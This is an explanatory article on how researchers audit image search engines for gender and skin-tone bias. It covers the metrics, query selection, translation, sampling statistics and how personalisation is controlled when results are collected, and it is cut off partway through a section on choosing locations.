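# Auditing search engines for demographic bias

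## What does an audit for demographic bias measure?

An audit for demographic bias tests whether a search engine shows some groups of people too rarely or less favorably than others. Researchers outside the company send the engine chosen queries, save the ranked results, label the people who appear by gender, skin tone or age, and compare each group's share with its share of a real population. Most of the well-known audits date from 2013 to 2022. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of various algorithms and found that 25 dealt with search, 12 with advertising and 8 with recommendation systems. Image search suits the method especially well because researchers can count the people in the pictures.

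### From the web to a page of pictures

Google's search engine works in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving results. In the first, programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download the text, images and video they find. They miss a lot because site owners can block them, some pages require a login, and Google's crawler fetches only some of the pages it discovers. Google also does not index images that a page loads through its style sheet rather than through an ordinary image tag.

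The index is the stored collection of pages and images from which the engine draws its results. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages, but a page that its crawler has fetched is not guaranteed to be included. Google also groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one from each group, so a hundred near-copies of a page do not usually produce a hundred results.

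Next the engine has to connect words to pictures, which is difficult because a photograph contains no words. Google says it uses alt text, a short description that a page's author writes for people who cannot see the image, and calls this the most important attribute an author can supply. It also uses captions, nearby text, the file name (a very weak clue) and computer vision, which is software that recognises what a picture shows. A picture therefore takes much of its meaning from the page around it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Describes Importance Of Page Image Is Embedded On For SEO* (2024) relays an example that John Mueller of Google gave in September 2024: a photo of a beach on a hotel's site stands for the beach by that hotel, while on a photographer's site it stands for the kind of picture the photographer can take. Portraits work the same way. A woman's photo beside the words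 "senior architect" on a firm's staff page is a good match for the query "architect", but the same photo in a wedding album is not, even though her job is the same.

The pool is all the indexed items that match a query. Google says that thousands and sometimes millions of items might match a single search, and that it ranks them using hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. For example, a search for bicycle repair shops gives different lists in Paris and Hong Kong.

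In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) labelled only the top 15 images for each query, because eye-tracking studies of five-column results pages had found that attention concentrates on the first three rows. A user may therefore take in only 15 of a million candidate images, and no stage of the selection was meant to produce a representative sample of people.

### Why the test comes from outside

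An audit here is a test of a system from outside, in which the auditor sends it chosen inputs and records its outputs. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) trace this social-science method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who devised such tests in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the best-known later study of this kind, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021).

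The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney applied the method to search in 2013. After finding an ad above the results for her own name that falsely suggested she had an arrest record, she collected the ads that Google served for more than 2,000 real people's names. Ads shown for Black-sounding names were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest. Any one of these ads might have had an innocent cause, and Metaxa and colleagues stress that an audit's findings appear only in aggregate.

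Search companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so auditors can't simply read the code. The companies do this partly for commercial reasons and partly because published rules would help spammers manipulate the rankings. Disclosure has worked to some extent for another kind of search. American Airlines ran a flight-booking system, SABRE, whose users tended to pick the first flight on the list, and the company tuned the list to put its own flights there. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

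Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosing the code would settle much, because nobody will find a line instructing the system to discriminate against people who are not white. A modern ranking system is large and its behaviour depends on the data it processes, so the discrimination may lie in the combination of code and data. This seems especially true of image search, where ranking code that never refers to gender can still fill a page with men if the photographs and captions skew towards men.

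Auditors still have only search engines' outputs to study, though European law has begun to provide for access to internal data. The Digital Services Act allows vetted researchers to obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. She said that Google, Bing and ChatGPT all fall under the law as search engines, but that regulators had not yet approved any requests for non-public data. Separate EU rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival engines and AI chatbots rather than researchers, as Southern (2026) reported in July in *Google Must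 Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*.

An audit of outputs can establish that a pattern exists without showing its cause. Sweeney's data, for example, fit two explanations that Metaxa and colleagues describe. Advertisers might have targeted Black-sounding names on purpose, or they might have supplied several versions of an ad to a system that favoured whichever one drew more clicks, in which case the searchers' own habits produced the pattern.

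### Share, base rate and gap

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor searches for "architect" and saves the top 50 images. Ten show buildings and floor plans. The other 40 show one person each, and labelers judge 10 of these people to be women and 30 to be men. Labour statistics put women at 40% of the country's architects.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
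| Group share | people in the group ÷ all people in the results | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Base rate | the group's percentage in the real population | 40% | 60% |
| Gap | group share − base rate | −15 points | +15 points |
| Ratio | group share ÷ base rate | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio | odds in the results ÷ odds in the population | (10 ÷ 30) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 0.5 | (30 ÷ 10) ÷ (60 ÷ 40) = 2 |

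The odds of a group are the number of people in it divided by the number of people outside it. A group's share is the number of people in it divided by the total number of people, so pictures without people are left out. An auditor who divided by all 50 images would get 20% for women instead of 25%, and a gap five points wider, only because the images include floor plans.

The gap is the easiest of these figures to read, but it hides scale. A group that falls from 50% to 48% and a group that falls from 3% to 1% both have a gap of −2 points, though the second has lost two thirds of its presence. The ratio shows this difference (0.96 against 0.33), but its size depends on which group is measured. On the architect page, women are 37.5% below their base rate and men are 25% above theirs, though both figures describe the same 40 pictures. The odds ratio avoids this problem because the values for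 the two groups, 0.5 and 2, are reciprocals. However, readers can mistake an odds ratio of 0.5 for a halving of the share. It means that the odds have halved, while the share has fallen by 37.5%, from 40% to 25%. If an audit reports the share and the base rate together, readers can calculate the other figures.

If a results page shows 40 people, replacing one man with one woman changes the gap by 2.5 points, so a small gap on one such page is weak evidence of bias.

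Images that show several people also complicate the count. If one image shows ten men and another shows one woman, women are 9% of the people but appear in half of the images. Gleason and colleagues split each image's weight equally among the people in it, so that a group photo does not outweigh a portrait simply because it shows more people. They then weighted each image by the clicks that its position on the page tends to attract. The result is closer to what users see but less transparent than a plain count.

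### When is a gap a bias?

In the résumé experiment, employers receive equivalent applications that differ only in the name, so equal treatment would mean equal callbacks. A search for "architect" has no matching search to compare it with. The auditor has to take a standard from elsewhere, and the audit's conclusion depends on which standard that is.

Much of this field starts from the definition in Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which calls a system biased if it will "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against individuals or groups. Gleason and colleagues quote this definition, as does *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2021). Friedman and Nissenbaum define unfairness as denying people some good, or giving them some undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. An audit needs to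 show that the discrimination is both systematic and unfair. A lopsided page that appears once and is gone the next day is not systematic, and a regular error that wrongs nobody is not unfair.

Statistics can help with the first half, by checking whether the gap persists over many queries and days. The second half is a moral judgement. Someone who thinks that image results should mirror the workforce will expect the invented architect page to show 40% women. Someone who thinks that the results should not give girls the impression that architecture is for men may expect 50%. These two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree. Choosing which population to use is also hard.

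Although image results don't deny anyone a job, they can affect what people believe about a group. Gleason and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers changed the gender mix of image results for occupations and found that viewers' estimates of the real mix also changed, by about 7% in the first experiment. The effect is modest, but it supports taking a persistent gap seriously.

Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its source. Pre-existing bias exists in society before anyone builds the system. For example, architecture firms might put more of their men than their women on their websites. Technical bias comes from design constraints and choices. An engine that relies on alt text will tend to miss pictures without it, and if those pictures show one group more than another, that group's share of the results falls. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or society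 change after the system is built. A profession might take in many more women within ten years while the engine still returns older photographs.

### Where the share can change

A group's share can change at each of several stages between the population and the results page. The figures below continue the architect example and are also invented.

| Stage | Women's share (invented) | What can move it |
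|---|---|---|
| People who work as architects | 40% | training, hiring, promotion |
| Photographs of architects on the web | 36% | whom firms and newspapers choose to picture and publish |
| Photographs with the word "architect" attached | 31% | captions, alt text, the text of the page |
| Matching photographs in the index (the pool) | 30% | crawler limits, merging of duplicates, exclusions |
| Top 50 results | 25% | ranking |

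Here the engine's ranking accounts for 5 of the 15 points. An outside auditor usually has only the first figure, from a labour survey, and the last, from the results page. Without another method to separate the effects of the ranking and the pool it ranks, the auditor can only guess whether the bias comes from the search engine or the web.

The effects of the stages can also cancel out. If captions raised women's share from 36% to 45% and the ranking then lowered it to 40%, the gap would be zero even though the ranking disadvantaged women. Some influences also don't fit in one row. Orphanou and colleagues list the places where bias can enter an algorithmic system, including the user's input, the user's reading of the output, and constraints from third parties, such as a local law that makes a search engine suppress some results.

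### Four decisions

Anyone auditing a search engine for demographic bias has to decide which queries to send, how to collect the results, how to classify the people in them and what to compare the counts with. Gleason and colleagues' study shows how much an audit's findings depend on each decision.

Earlier researchers had mostly made up their own queries, often job titles. Gleason and colleagues instead used 54,070 image queries that 643 consenting US residents had typed in 2020. They kept only open-ended people queries, which return pictures of people but don't name a person or a demographic group. That left 1,481 queries, under 3% of the total. Fashion, which an audit of job titles alone would have missed, was by far the largest category.

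A program ran the queries on Google and Bing from Boston in August 2022, without a user profile. The results therefore reflect one place and time, and in some cases differ from what the participants had seen two years earlier.

Paid workers then labelled the people with visible faces in the top 15 images for a sample of 220 queries. They recorded skin tone, age and perceived gender, which is the gender a viewer assigns to a pictured person and may differ from the person's own. Researchers usually check such labels with kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.85 for gender but only between 0.44 and 0.52 for skin tone, so findings about skin tone rest on less reliable labels.

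For gender, the standard was the US Census figure of 50.4% women. No query category differed from it detectably. The 95% confidence interval for the share of feminine-presenting people in sports was 19% to 48%, which excludes the census figure, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of categories compared. With at most 20 labelled queries per category, a sizeable gap could easily go undetected. The census has no figure for skin tone, so Gleason and colleagues used 5.5, the midpoint of the ten-step Monk Skin Tone Scale. Every category was lighter than that, and the overall averages were 3.19 on Google and 2.99 on Bing. Because the midpoint of a scale is not a population average, these results show that the pictures cluster at the light end, but not how far darker-skinned people fall short of their share of the US public.

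## Which searches should an audit run?

An audit cannot run every search that people make, so its queries are a sample from some larger set. That set might be the job titles in a labour survey, which represent the work people do, or the queries in browser histories, which represent what people search for. Two audits that sample from such different sets can reach different conclusions about the same engine without contradicting each other.

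### From 535 occupations to 45

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked whether the share of women in Google's image results for an occupation matches the share who work in it. They needed occupations with a known gender split and an obvious search term. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics supplied a list of 535 occupations, with an estimate of the share of women in each.

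The researchers made their first cuts before running any searches. They removed categories that join several jobs, such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", and categories that nobody would type, such as "Miscellaneous media and communication workers". They also removed jobs that people usually name with a gendered word, such as "tailor" and "seamstress". The word "seamstress" already specifies a woman, so we could learn little about the engine from finding women in the results. Most of the other titles were easy to turn into search terms. Where a title needed interpretation, as when "Police and sheriff's patrol officers" became "police officer", all three researchers had to agree on the term. This left 96 occupations.

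Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of the 96 terms between 26 and 29 July 2013, and three online workers labelled every image. The researchers then made a second round of cuts based on the images. "Dishwasher" returned mostly machines, and "baker" returned many people with the surname Baker. "Firefighter" returned dark silhouettes in uniform, which some workers labelled as male anyway, and a majority of workers agreed on only 64% of the images, below the 80% that the researchers required.

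The researchers dropped the occupation "hairdresser" for a different reason. Many pictures showed a hairdresser and a client together. The researchers considered asking the labelers which person did the job, but decided against it because a labeler who thinks of hairdressers as women would tend to pick the woman. The stereotype would then affect the data meant to measure it.

These cuts left 45 occupations, about 8% of the original 535. Kay and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check that the 45 still resembled the full list. For each percentage of women, the test compares the fraction of the 45 occupations at or below that percentage with the same fraction for the 535. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two fractions. For gender, D was 0.0997, so the fractions never differed by more than ten percentage points. The p-value was 0.765, which means that random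 draws of 45 occupations would differ from the full list by at least that much about three times in four. The tests for the shares of Asian, Black and Hispanic workers also found no significant difference.

This is only partly reassuring. By the usual formula, a sample of 45 fails such a test at the 5% level only when D reaches about 0.2, so a moderate mismatch could have gone unnoticed. The test also compares only workforces. Photographers tend to show hairdressers with a client, for example, and image results for such jobs might differ from results for jobs whose workers are shown alone, even if both kinds of job employ similar shares of women. Kay and colleagues went on to find that image results slightly exaggerate the gender split, but they showed this only for occupations with a plain name and clear pictures of workers.

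*Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Pew Research Center, 2018) started from the same statistics but selected job titles differently. It split joint titles, which Kay and colleagues had dropped, so "models and demonstrators" became two queries. It kept only occupations with at least 100,000 US workers, then used Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to others, to drop any title less popular than "childcare worker". Without this last step, the list would have included queries like "eligibility interviewers, government programs", which returned pictures from a few specialised websites that happened to use the phrase.

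The reviewers then looked at the images for each remaining job. In the US analysis, only 44% of the searches returned mostly pictures of people doing the job. "Physical therapist", for example, mainly returned pictures of patients. Kay and colleagues lost a similar proportion at this stage (51 of 96 jobs), so an auditor who wants to finish with 50 job titles should start with more than 100.

### Traits and the plain "person"

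Job titles cover only part of what people believe about men and women. In *Competent Men and Warm Women*, Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017) borrowed a method that psychologists have used since the 1930s, when Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly asked Princeton students which character traits fitted which ethnic groups. Otterbacher and colleagues requested up to 1,000 images for "person", and then for 68 queries of the form "intelligent person" or "emotional person", in Bing's UK, US, Indian and South African markets.

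The 68 adjectives in one audit came from an earlier study by psychologists in five countries, who had chosen words that were comparable across languages in tone and frequency. Using an existing list protects the audit against the common suspicion that the auditor tried hundreds of adjectives and published only the ones with embarrassing results.

Trait queries also don't need a base rate. No labour survey counts intelligent people by gender, but an auditor can compare "intelligent person" with "person" on the same engine. Across all 1,000 results for "person", 42% of the photos showed only men or boys and 18% only women or girls. The rest showed mixed groups or people whose gender was unclear. Otterbacher and colleagues sorted the traits into clusters by the gender mix of their photos. In the cluster with "ambitious", "intelligent" and "rational", men averaged 38% of the photos and women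 19%. In the cluster with "emotional", "sensitive" and "warm", women averaged 37% and men 23%.

The researchers took this as the familiar stereotype of competent men and warm women, but the clusters fit it less closely than those examples suggest. The masculine cluster also contains "lazy" and "gullible", and the feminine one contains "self-confident" and "detached". "Fair" is in the feminine cluster too, perhaps because it has a double meaning, like "baker", and "fair person" can mean someone with light hair or skin.

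A set of 68 trait queries can support a claim about how an engine associates character with gender, but not about how often users see that association. Otterbacher and colleagues argue that journalists and marketers do search for pictures of abstract qualities, and the real queries that Gleason and colleagues collected include "optimistic", but this doesn't show how common such searches are.

An audit that searches only for "person" depends on a single word, and the results vary by engine. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, sent the query to four engines in March 2021. Bing and Yandex showed far more men than women, Baidu showed far more women than men, and Google's results were about even. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, cites this work for the claim that generic queries like "person" "continue to privilege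 men", but that was true of two of the four engines. A company can also easily correct the results for one well-known query without fixing others, so auditors send altered versions as well.

### What people type

To collect real queries, Gleason and colleagues had the survey company YouGov recruit 2,000 US residents between August and December 2020. Of these, 926 agreed to install a browser extension that recorded their browsing history, and the researchers used image searches from 643 of them. Most of those searches had nothing to do with the demographics of strangers, so they filtered the searches in four steps.

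| Step | Queries left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct image queries | 54,070 | 100% |
| At least 25% of the images show a person | 21,539 | 40% |
| The query names no particular person or thing | 4,387 | 8% |
| The images are safe for work | 3,728 | 7% |
| Two researchers checked the rest by hand | 1,481 | 3% |

The name filter removed the largest share of queries, about 80% of those that reached it. A search for "Taylor Swift" returns Taylor Swift, so the engine has no choice about whom to show. The researchers dropped a query if a language-processing program found a name in it, if Google displayed the kind of information panel it shows for known people and things, or if the query contained "meme" or "gif". They preferred losing some good queries to letting names through. Even so, a final check by hand found names of celebrities, characters and brands in 1,673 of the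 3,728 remaining queries (45%), which software alone would have left in the sample.

The hand check also removed 306 queries with a demographic word, 209 that were not really about people and 49 with unsuitable images. (These removals leave 1,491 queries, ten more than the reported total.)

Gleason and colleagues report that open-ended people queries make up under 5% of distinct queries. The 1,481 they kept make up 2.7%. Even with every query they removed for explicit images or for a demographic word, the share would be about 4.6%.

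Fashion made up over 30% of the 1,481 queries. Art, children and sports each accounted for 5 to 10%, and no other category reached 5%. These figures are the best available evidence, though indirect, that audits of job titles study searches most people seldom make. The researchers sorted the queries using a general list of subjects that has headings for medicine, law and the military but none for occupations. A search for "doctor" would probably count as medicine, so the number of job searches is unknown.

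The season and the participants also affect which searches a study collects. "Face mask" is one of the example queries under fashion, and "covid patients" appears under medicine, as one would expect in autumn 2020. About 80% of the participants were white, compared with 59% of the population, and none were under 18. A browser extension would also miss searches in phone apps.

Removing queries with demographic words makes sense when auditing what an engine shows by default, but those queries may show who is unhappy with the default. Gleason and colleagues describe a user who goes from "fall outfits" to "fall outfits for women" to "fall outfits for black women". They found that demographic words were more common in refined queries than in first attempts, and that the share of people queries containing "Black" was about 9 percentage points higher among Black participants than among white participants.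 An audit that uses only neutral queries misses the extra work of users who have to add a word to find people like themselves.

Searches for people's names can also be worth auditing. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) reports on searches for candidates before the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Because an official list of candidates is complete, the auditor doesn't have to guess what the queries represent. The images slightly under-represented women overall, and even searches for a woman's name showed as many men as women. A name evidently has much less influence on who appears in the results when it belongs to a little-known politician than when it belongs to a pop star.

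### A hundred images from one query

If an auditor runs 20 job queries and labels 100 images for each, the 2,000 labels are not independent, so a margin of error that treats them as independent would be wrong. The 100 images for "nurse" come from the same pool and the same ranking, so if 45 of the first 50 show women, most of the next 50 probably will too. Labeling more images for "nurse" makes the estimate for that query more precise but doesn't show how the engine handles "welder".

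Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if images from one query are no more alike than images from different queries, and 1 if every image from a query shows the same gender. For n queries with m images each, the number of independent observations that the data are worth is roughly

n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ were 0.2, the 20 queries with 100 images each would be equivalent to 2,000 ÷ 20.8, or about 96, independent observations. Labelling the same number of images across 200 queries, with 10 images each, would be equivalent to 2,000 ÷ 2.8, or about 714. With only 20 queries, the figure could never exceed 100, however many images were labelled.

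The usual remedy is to treat the query as the sampling unit. To find a margin of error, Gleason and colleagues used the bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new sample. They drew queries at random from their own list, allowing repeats, and included all the images for each query drawn. They recomputed the average, repeated this 1,000 times, and used the range of the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

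Repeating a search doesn't add queries either. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, had 200 automated browsers search for "artificial intelligence" on six engines. The 33 browsers that finished the task on Google found only 11 different images between them in their top ten results. This showed how little the results varied by chance, but it was still one query. Likewise, Otterbacher and colleagues searched in four markets, but for a typical trait about 80% of the 1,000 images were the same in the UK and South Africa, so searching both added little to searching one.

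Ulloa and colleagues analysed 6,045 images for "person" and "intelligent person", and their tests give very small p-values. The count includes many repeats, because different browsers in different places received the same pictures. The results can support a claim about those two queries on the four engines in the month studied, but not about traits like intelligence in general, because they tested only one adjective.

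If a claim concerns only one page, such as the share of women in today's top 100 results for "architect", the auditor has every result, so there is no sampling error. The only uncertainty comes from labelling mistakes and changes to the page over time.

### Counting queries or counting searches

Participants in the study by Gleason and colleagues made 107,264 searches using 54,302 distinct queries, an average of about two searches per query. An auditor has to decide whether to give a query that people make constantly more weight than one made only once. All the numbers in this example are invented.

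| Query | Searches per month | Women in results | Base rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer outfits | 60,000 | 64% | 50% | +14 |
| haircut | 25,000 | 46% | 50% | −4 |
| lawyer | 10,000 | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| chef | 5,000 | 12% | 24% | −12 |

The plain average of the four gaps is −3 points, which suggests that the engine under-represents women. Weighting each gap by its query's share of all searches gives 0.60 × 14 − 0.25 × 4 − 0.10 × 10 − 0.05 × 12 = +5.8 points, so the engine now seems to over-represent women. Both averages are correct, the plain one for the typical topic and the weighted one for the typical search. An audit should report both, along with the individual gaps, because in either average the gap for outfits offsets the gap for chefs.

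Weighting also reduces precision. The number of equally weighted queries that would give the same precision is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0025), or about 2.3 queries instead of 4.

Another weakness of raw search counts is that a few people search a great deal. Participants averaged 4.9 Google Images searches a day with a standard deviation of 31.7, so a handful of heavy users could dominate a sample weighted by searches. Giving each participant the same total weight avoids this, so the result describes the typical user.

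An auditor who samples by category and wants an average for the whole engine should also weight each category's result by that category's share of searches. Gleason and colleagues capped each category at 20 labelled queries, so fashion made up only 9% of the labelled set, against more than 30% of the full set. Their weights for group photos and page position don't correct for this. Reweighting by category would probably change little for skin tone, because every category skewed light, but it could change the figure for gender, because fashion was among the categories with the most women.

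### Translating a query

Auditors who cover several countries have to translate their queries, and a translated query can mean something different. Pew Research Center ran job searches for 18 countries with the help of a translation company. The Arabic word for "janitor" returned football goalkeepers in Saudi Arabia, and the German "Barmixer" returned only pictures of a cocktail shaker. "Compliance officer" had no Italian equivalent. Reviewers checked 1,800 sets of images and judged 43% of the jobs usable, almost the same rate as in the United States.

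Grammatical gender is harder to deal with, because the query looks correct. In German, "Musiker" means a male musician or a musician of unspecified gender, and "Musikerin" means a woman. Pew's researchers searched for the form that speakers use when they don't know the person's gender, usually the masculine one, which is a sensible guess at what a user would type. But the caption under a photo of a woman is likely to say "Musikerin", so a search for "Musiker" may miss her unless the engine treats the two forms as one word. If a German results page shows more men than its English counterpart, the difference could therefore be due to German grammar as much as to the engine or the country.

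According to *Effects of the generic masculine and its alternatives*, readers and listeners similarly think of women less often when they meet the masculine form. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) gave two image generators prompts for science and engineering jobs in the German masculine, in a German form that names both women and men, and in English. Every version produced too many men, but the form that names both produced fewer. Rinner (2025), reporting on a study from the Technical University of Munich that covered more languages, describes the strongest stereotypes for masculine prompts. Because image generators make new pictures and search engines pick existing ones, these results only suggest what an auditor might find.

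Auditors can avoid the problem by choosing a word with a single form. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google for "person" in 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 countries that November. In Spanish the word is "la persona" for a man or a woman, whereas a doctor is "el doctor" or "la doctora". They translated the word with Google Translate and checked each translation by translating it back into English. Countries whose languages have gendered nouns didn't differ significantly from the others in either round, although the difference in the first round was fairly close to significant (p = 0.093). The comparison between Turkey and Finland is more persuasive. Turkish and Finnish both lack grammatical gender, yet men made up about 90% of the results in Turkey and about 50% in Finland.

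The drawback is that each country's score depends on one word. For countries in both rounds, the August and November scores correlated at 0.60, so one round explains only about 36% of the variation in the other. The scores are reliable enough to show a pattern across 50 countries, but not to rank one country against its neighbour.

*Invisible in Search?* (2025) describes a more recent audit in which researchers searched for both "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" in the official languages of 35 locations. Using both forms is an easy precaution, since a plural may well bring up more group photographs than a singular.

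### A sampling plan

In this invented example, a consumer agency wants to know how an image search engine represents women in the United States and Germany, and it has the budget to label about 10,000 images. It draws three sets of queries in each country.

| Set | Queries needed | How the agency draws them | What it can then claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 60 | at random from national labour statistics, 12 from each of five bands of women's share | how results compare with the workforce, for jobs with a plain name |
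| Real searches | 200 | at random from the logged queries of a paid panel, with equal weight for each panel member | what users see when they look for pictures of people |
| Traits | 69 | a published list of 68 adjectives, used in full, plus "person" | whether a character trait changes the gender mix |

With 15 images per query, the total is 329 × 2 × 15 = 9,870 images. The agency could have labelled 100 images per query and run far fewer queries. Suppose the gaps vary between queries with a standard deviation of 24 points with 15 images per query and 21 points with 100. For the real searches, 200 queries with 15 images each would give a margin of error of about 3 points. Thirty queries with 100 images each would also require 3,000 labels, but the margin would be 7 to 8 points.

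The agency writes down its exclusion rules before it looks at any results, so that nobody can drop a query because its gap is inconvenient. It starts with 140 job titles per country because it expects to drop more than half. It logs every title it drops, with the reason, and compares the dropped and kept jobs on women's share and workforce size. If it drops most of the jobs that involve clients, it says so next to the result.

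For Germany, two native speakers translate the terms independently, settle their differences and look at a page of images for each term before anyone labels it. The agency runs every German job in the masculine, in the feminine and in the form that names both, and reports the three separately. The main comparison uses only the masculine form, because the agency's panel members usually typed it. The extra searches add 120 queries and 1,800 images. To offset this, the agency labels 12 images per query instead of 15.

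## How are the results collected?

Two people who type the same query at the same moment can get different results. Search engines personalise results by location, language and account. Search companies also run A/B tests, in which some users get an altered page. An auditor who compares results from London and Los Angeles therefore needs to know how much two identical searches from London would differ.

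| What can differ | How to hold it constant | How to vary it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | all browsers send the query at the same moment | repeat the whole run on other days |
| Location | one block of internet addresses, or one set of GPS coordinates | the same words from several places |
| Language | the same words and language setting | several languages from one place |
| Account and history | sign out and clear the browser's stored data | accounts that differ in one trait |
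| The previous search | a pause, a cleaned browser, a random order of queries | the same query with and without another before it |
| Device | the same browser and window size | half the searches in each browser |
| Company experiments | impossible from outside | impossible from outside |

Auditors can't switch off a search company's experiments, but they can measure the effect on results with a control pair, two browsers with identical settings that send the same query at the same moment. Any difference between the two browsers' results is noise, and a difference between two cities or two accounts matters only if it is larger than that noise.

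### Measuring personalisation

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues used control pairs to study Google's text results in autumn 2012. They paid 200 people in the United States to sign in to Google and run 80 searches through the researchers' server. As each query passed through, the server also sent it from two new accounts with almost no history. Averaged over all positions on the page, the participants' results differed from the new accounts' results 11.7 percentage points more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other.

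The true figure was probably higher, because the set-up required an unencrypted version of Google on which the company had disabled some personalisation. Results varied most for searches about shops and political topics, such as "home depot" and "human rights", and least for factual ones like "what is gout". Results near the top of the page changed less than those further down.

To find the causes, the researchers created accounts that differed in one trait. For gender, they made a male account, a female account, one marked "other" and a second female account as the control. Each account sent the same 120 queries every day for a week. Gender, age, browser, operating system and a scripted history of searches and clicks made no measurable difference. Signing in changed the order of the results, and location changed which results appeared, with an average Jaccard index of 0.91 between places.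 This index is the number of results that two pages share, divided by the number of distinct results across both pages. A page of ten results and the same page with one result added would score 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91.

A new account with a few days of scripted browsing is a poor substitute for years of real use, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of long histories. An extended version of the study by Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), also titled *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, added 100 Bing users and found that personalisation affected 15.8% of their results. Again, only signing in and location had a measurable effect.

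The team also found that one search can affect the next. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters returned a page about whether the chain had a shop in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after about ten minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between queries. Without a pause, an auditor who searched for "women's football" and then "coach" might find many women coaches only because of the earlier query. Gleason and colleagues ran their queries in random order, which stops the effect from always falling on the same query but doesn't remove it.

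Other researchers have collected results from volunteers. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig) analysed results that more than 4,000 people donated during Germany's 2017 election campaign and found very little room for personalisation. However, *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) found significant differences by query type, participants' characteristics and date. This method shows what real people receive, but volunteers are self-selected, and their histories, devices and locations all vary at once. Gleason and colleagues, who took only the queries from volunteers, point out that nobody knows whether the findings about accounts and location hold for image search.

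### Noise in a group share

An auditor of image search should measure noise in each group's share of the results as well as in the list of results. If an engine replaces one photo of a man with another, the Jaccard index falls but the share of women stays the same.

In an invented example, an auditor sends 50 queries twice from Boston and once from Denver, all at the same moment. The difference in women's share has a standard deviation of 4 points between the two Boston pages and 5 points between a Boston page and a Denver page. The variances of independent sources add, so location contributes a standard deviation of √(5² − 4²), or 3 points, rather than the 1 point found by subtracting 4 from 5.

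Noise raises some shares and lowers others, so it mostly cancels out in an average over many queries. It matters most for claims about a single query or city.

### Hundreds of browsers at once

Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, describe 15 rounds of data collection between February 2020 and May 2021, with 20 to 720 automated browsers in each. They rented computers from Amazon and installed a program that imitates a user in Chrome and Firefox. The program clears the browser's stored data, waits for the exact minute, types the query, and scrolls through the text, news, image and video results, aiming for 50 of each. A new set of searches starts every seven minutes.

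The researchers' main measure of success was coverage, the proportion of browsers that returned at least one page of results. Coverage was usually above 80%, but it varied by browser and search engine. In October 2020, only 30% of the Chrome browsers returned Google's text results, against 99% of the Firefox browsers, because Google detected the automation more often in Chrome. An auditor who had assigned Chrome to one city and Firefox to another would have lost most of the data from the first city. Yandex, a Russian engine, blocked repeated text and news searches but not image searches. The largest run overloaded the researchers' server, and only 15% of the Chrome browsers in that run delivered Google image results.

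The researchers later made each browser move to a different engine after every query. This sends fewer requests to each engine from any one address, and a broken machine affects all engines equally. They also recommend saving the full code of every page, because engines change their layouts without notice. The saved page also shows whether the engine changed the query, as when one engine changed "protesta", Spanish for protest, to "protestant".

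When many browsers collect the same page of results, the auditor has to decide how to combine the copies. In their audit of pictures of artificial intelligence, Makhortykh and colleagues pooled the images from all browsers and removed duplicates. This counts a picture that one browser received as much as one that every browser received. Weighting each picture by the number of browsers that received it would come closer to what users see.

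### Choosing locations

The simplest design puts the same number of browsers in every combination of conditions. *Googling the Big Lie* (2024), an audit of searches about the 2020 US election, used 360 browsers, with 40 for each of three search engines in each of three places (Ohio, Northern California and London).

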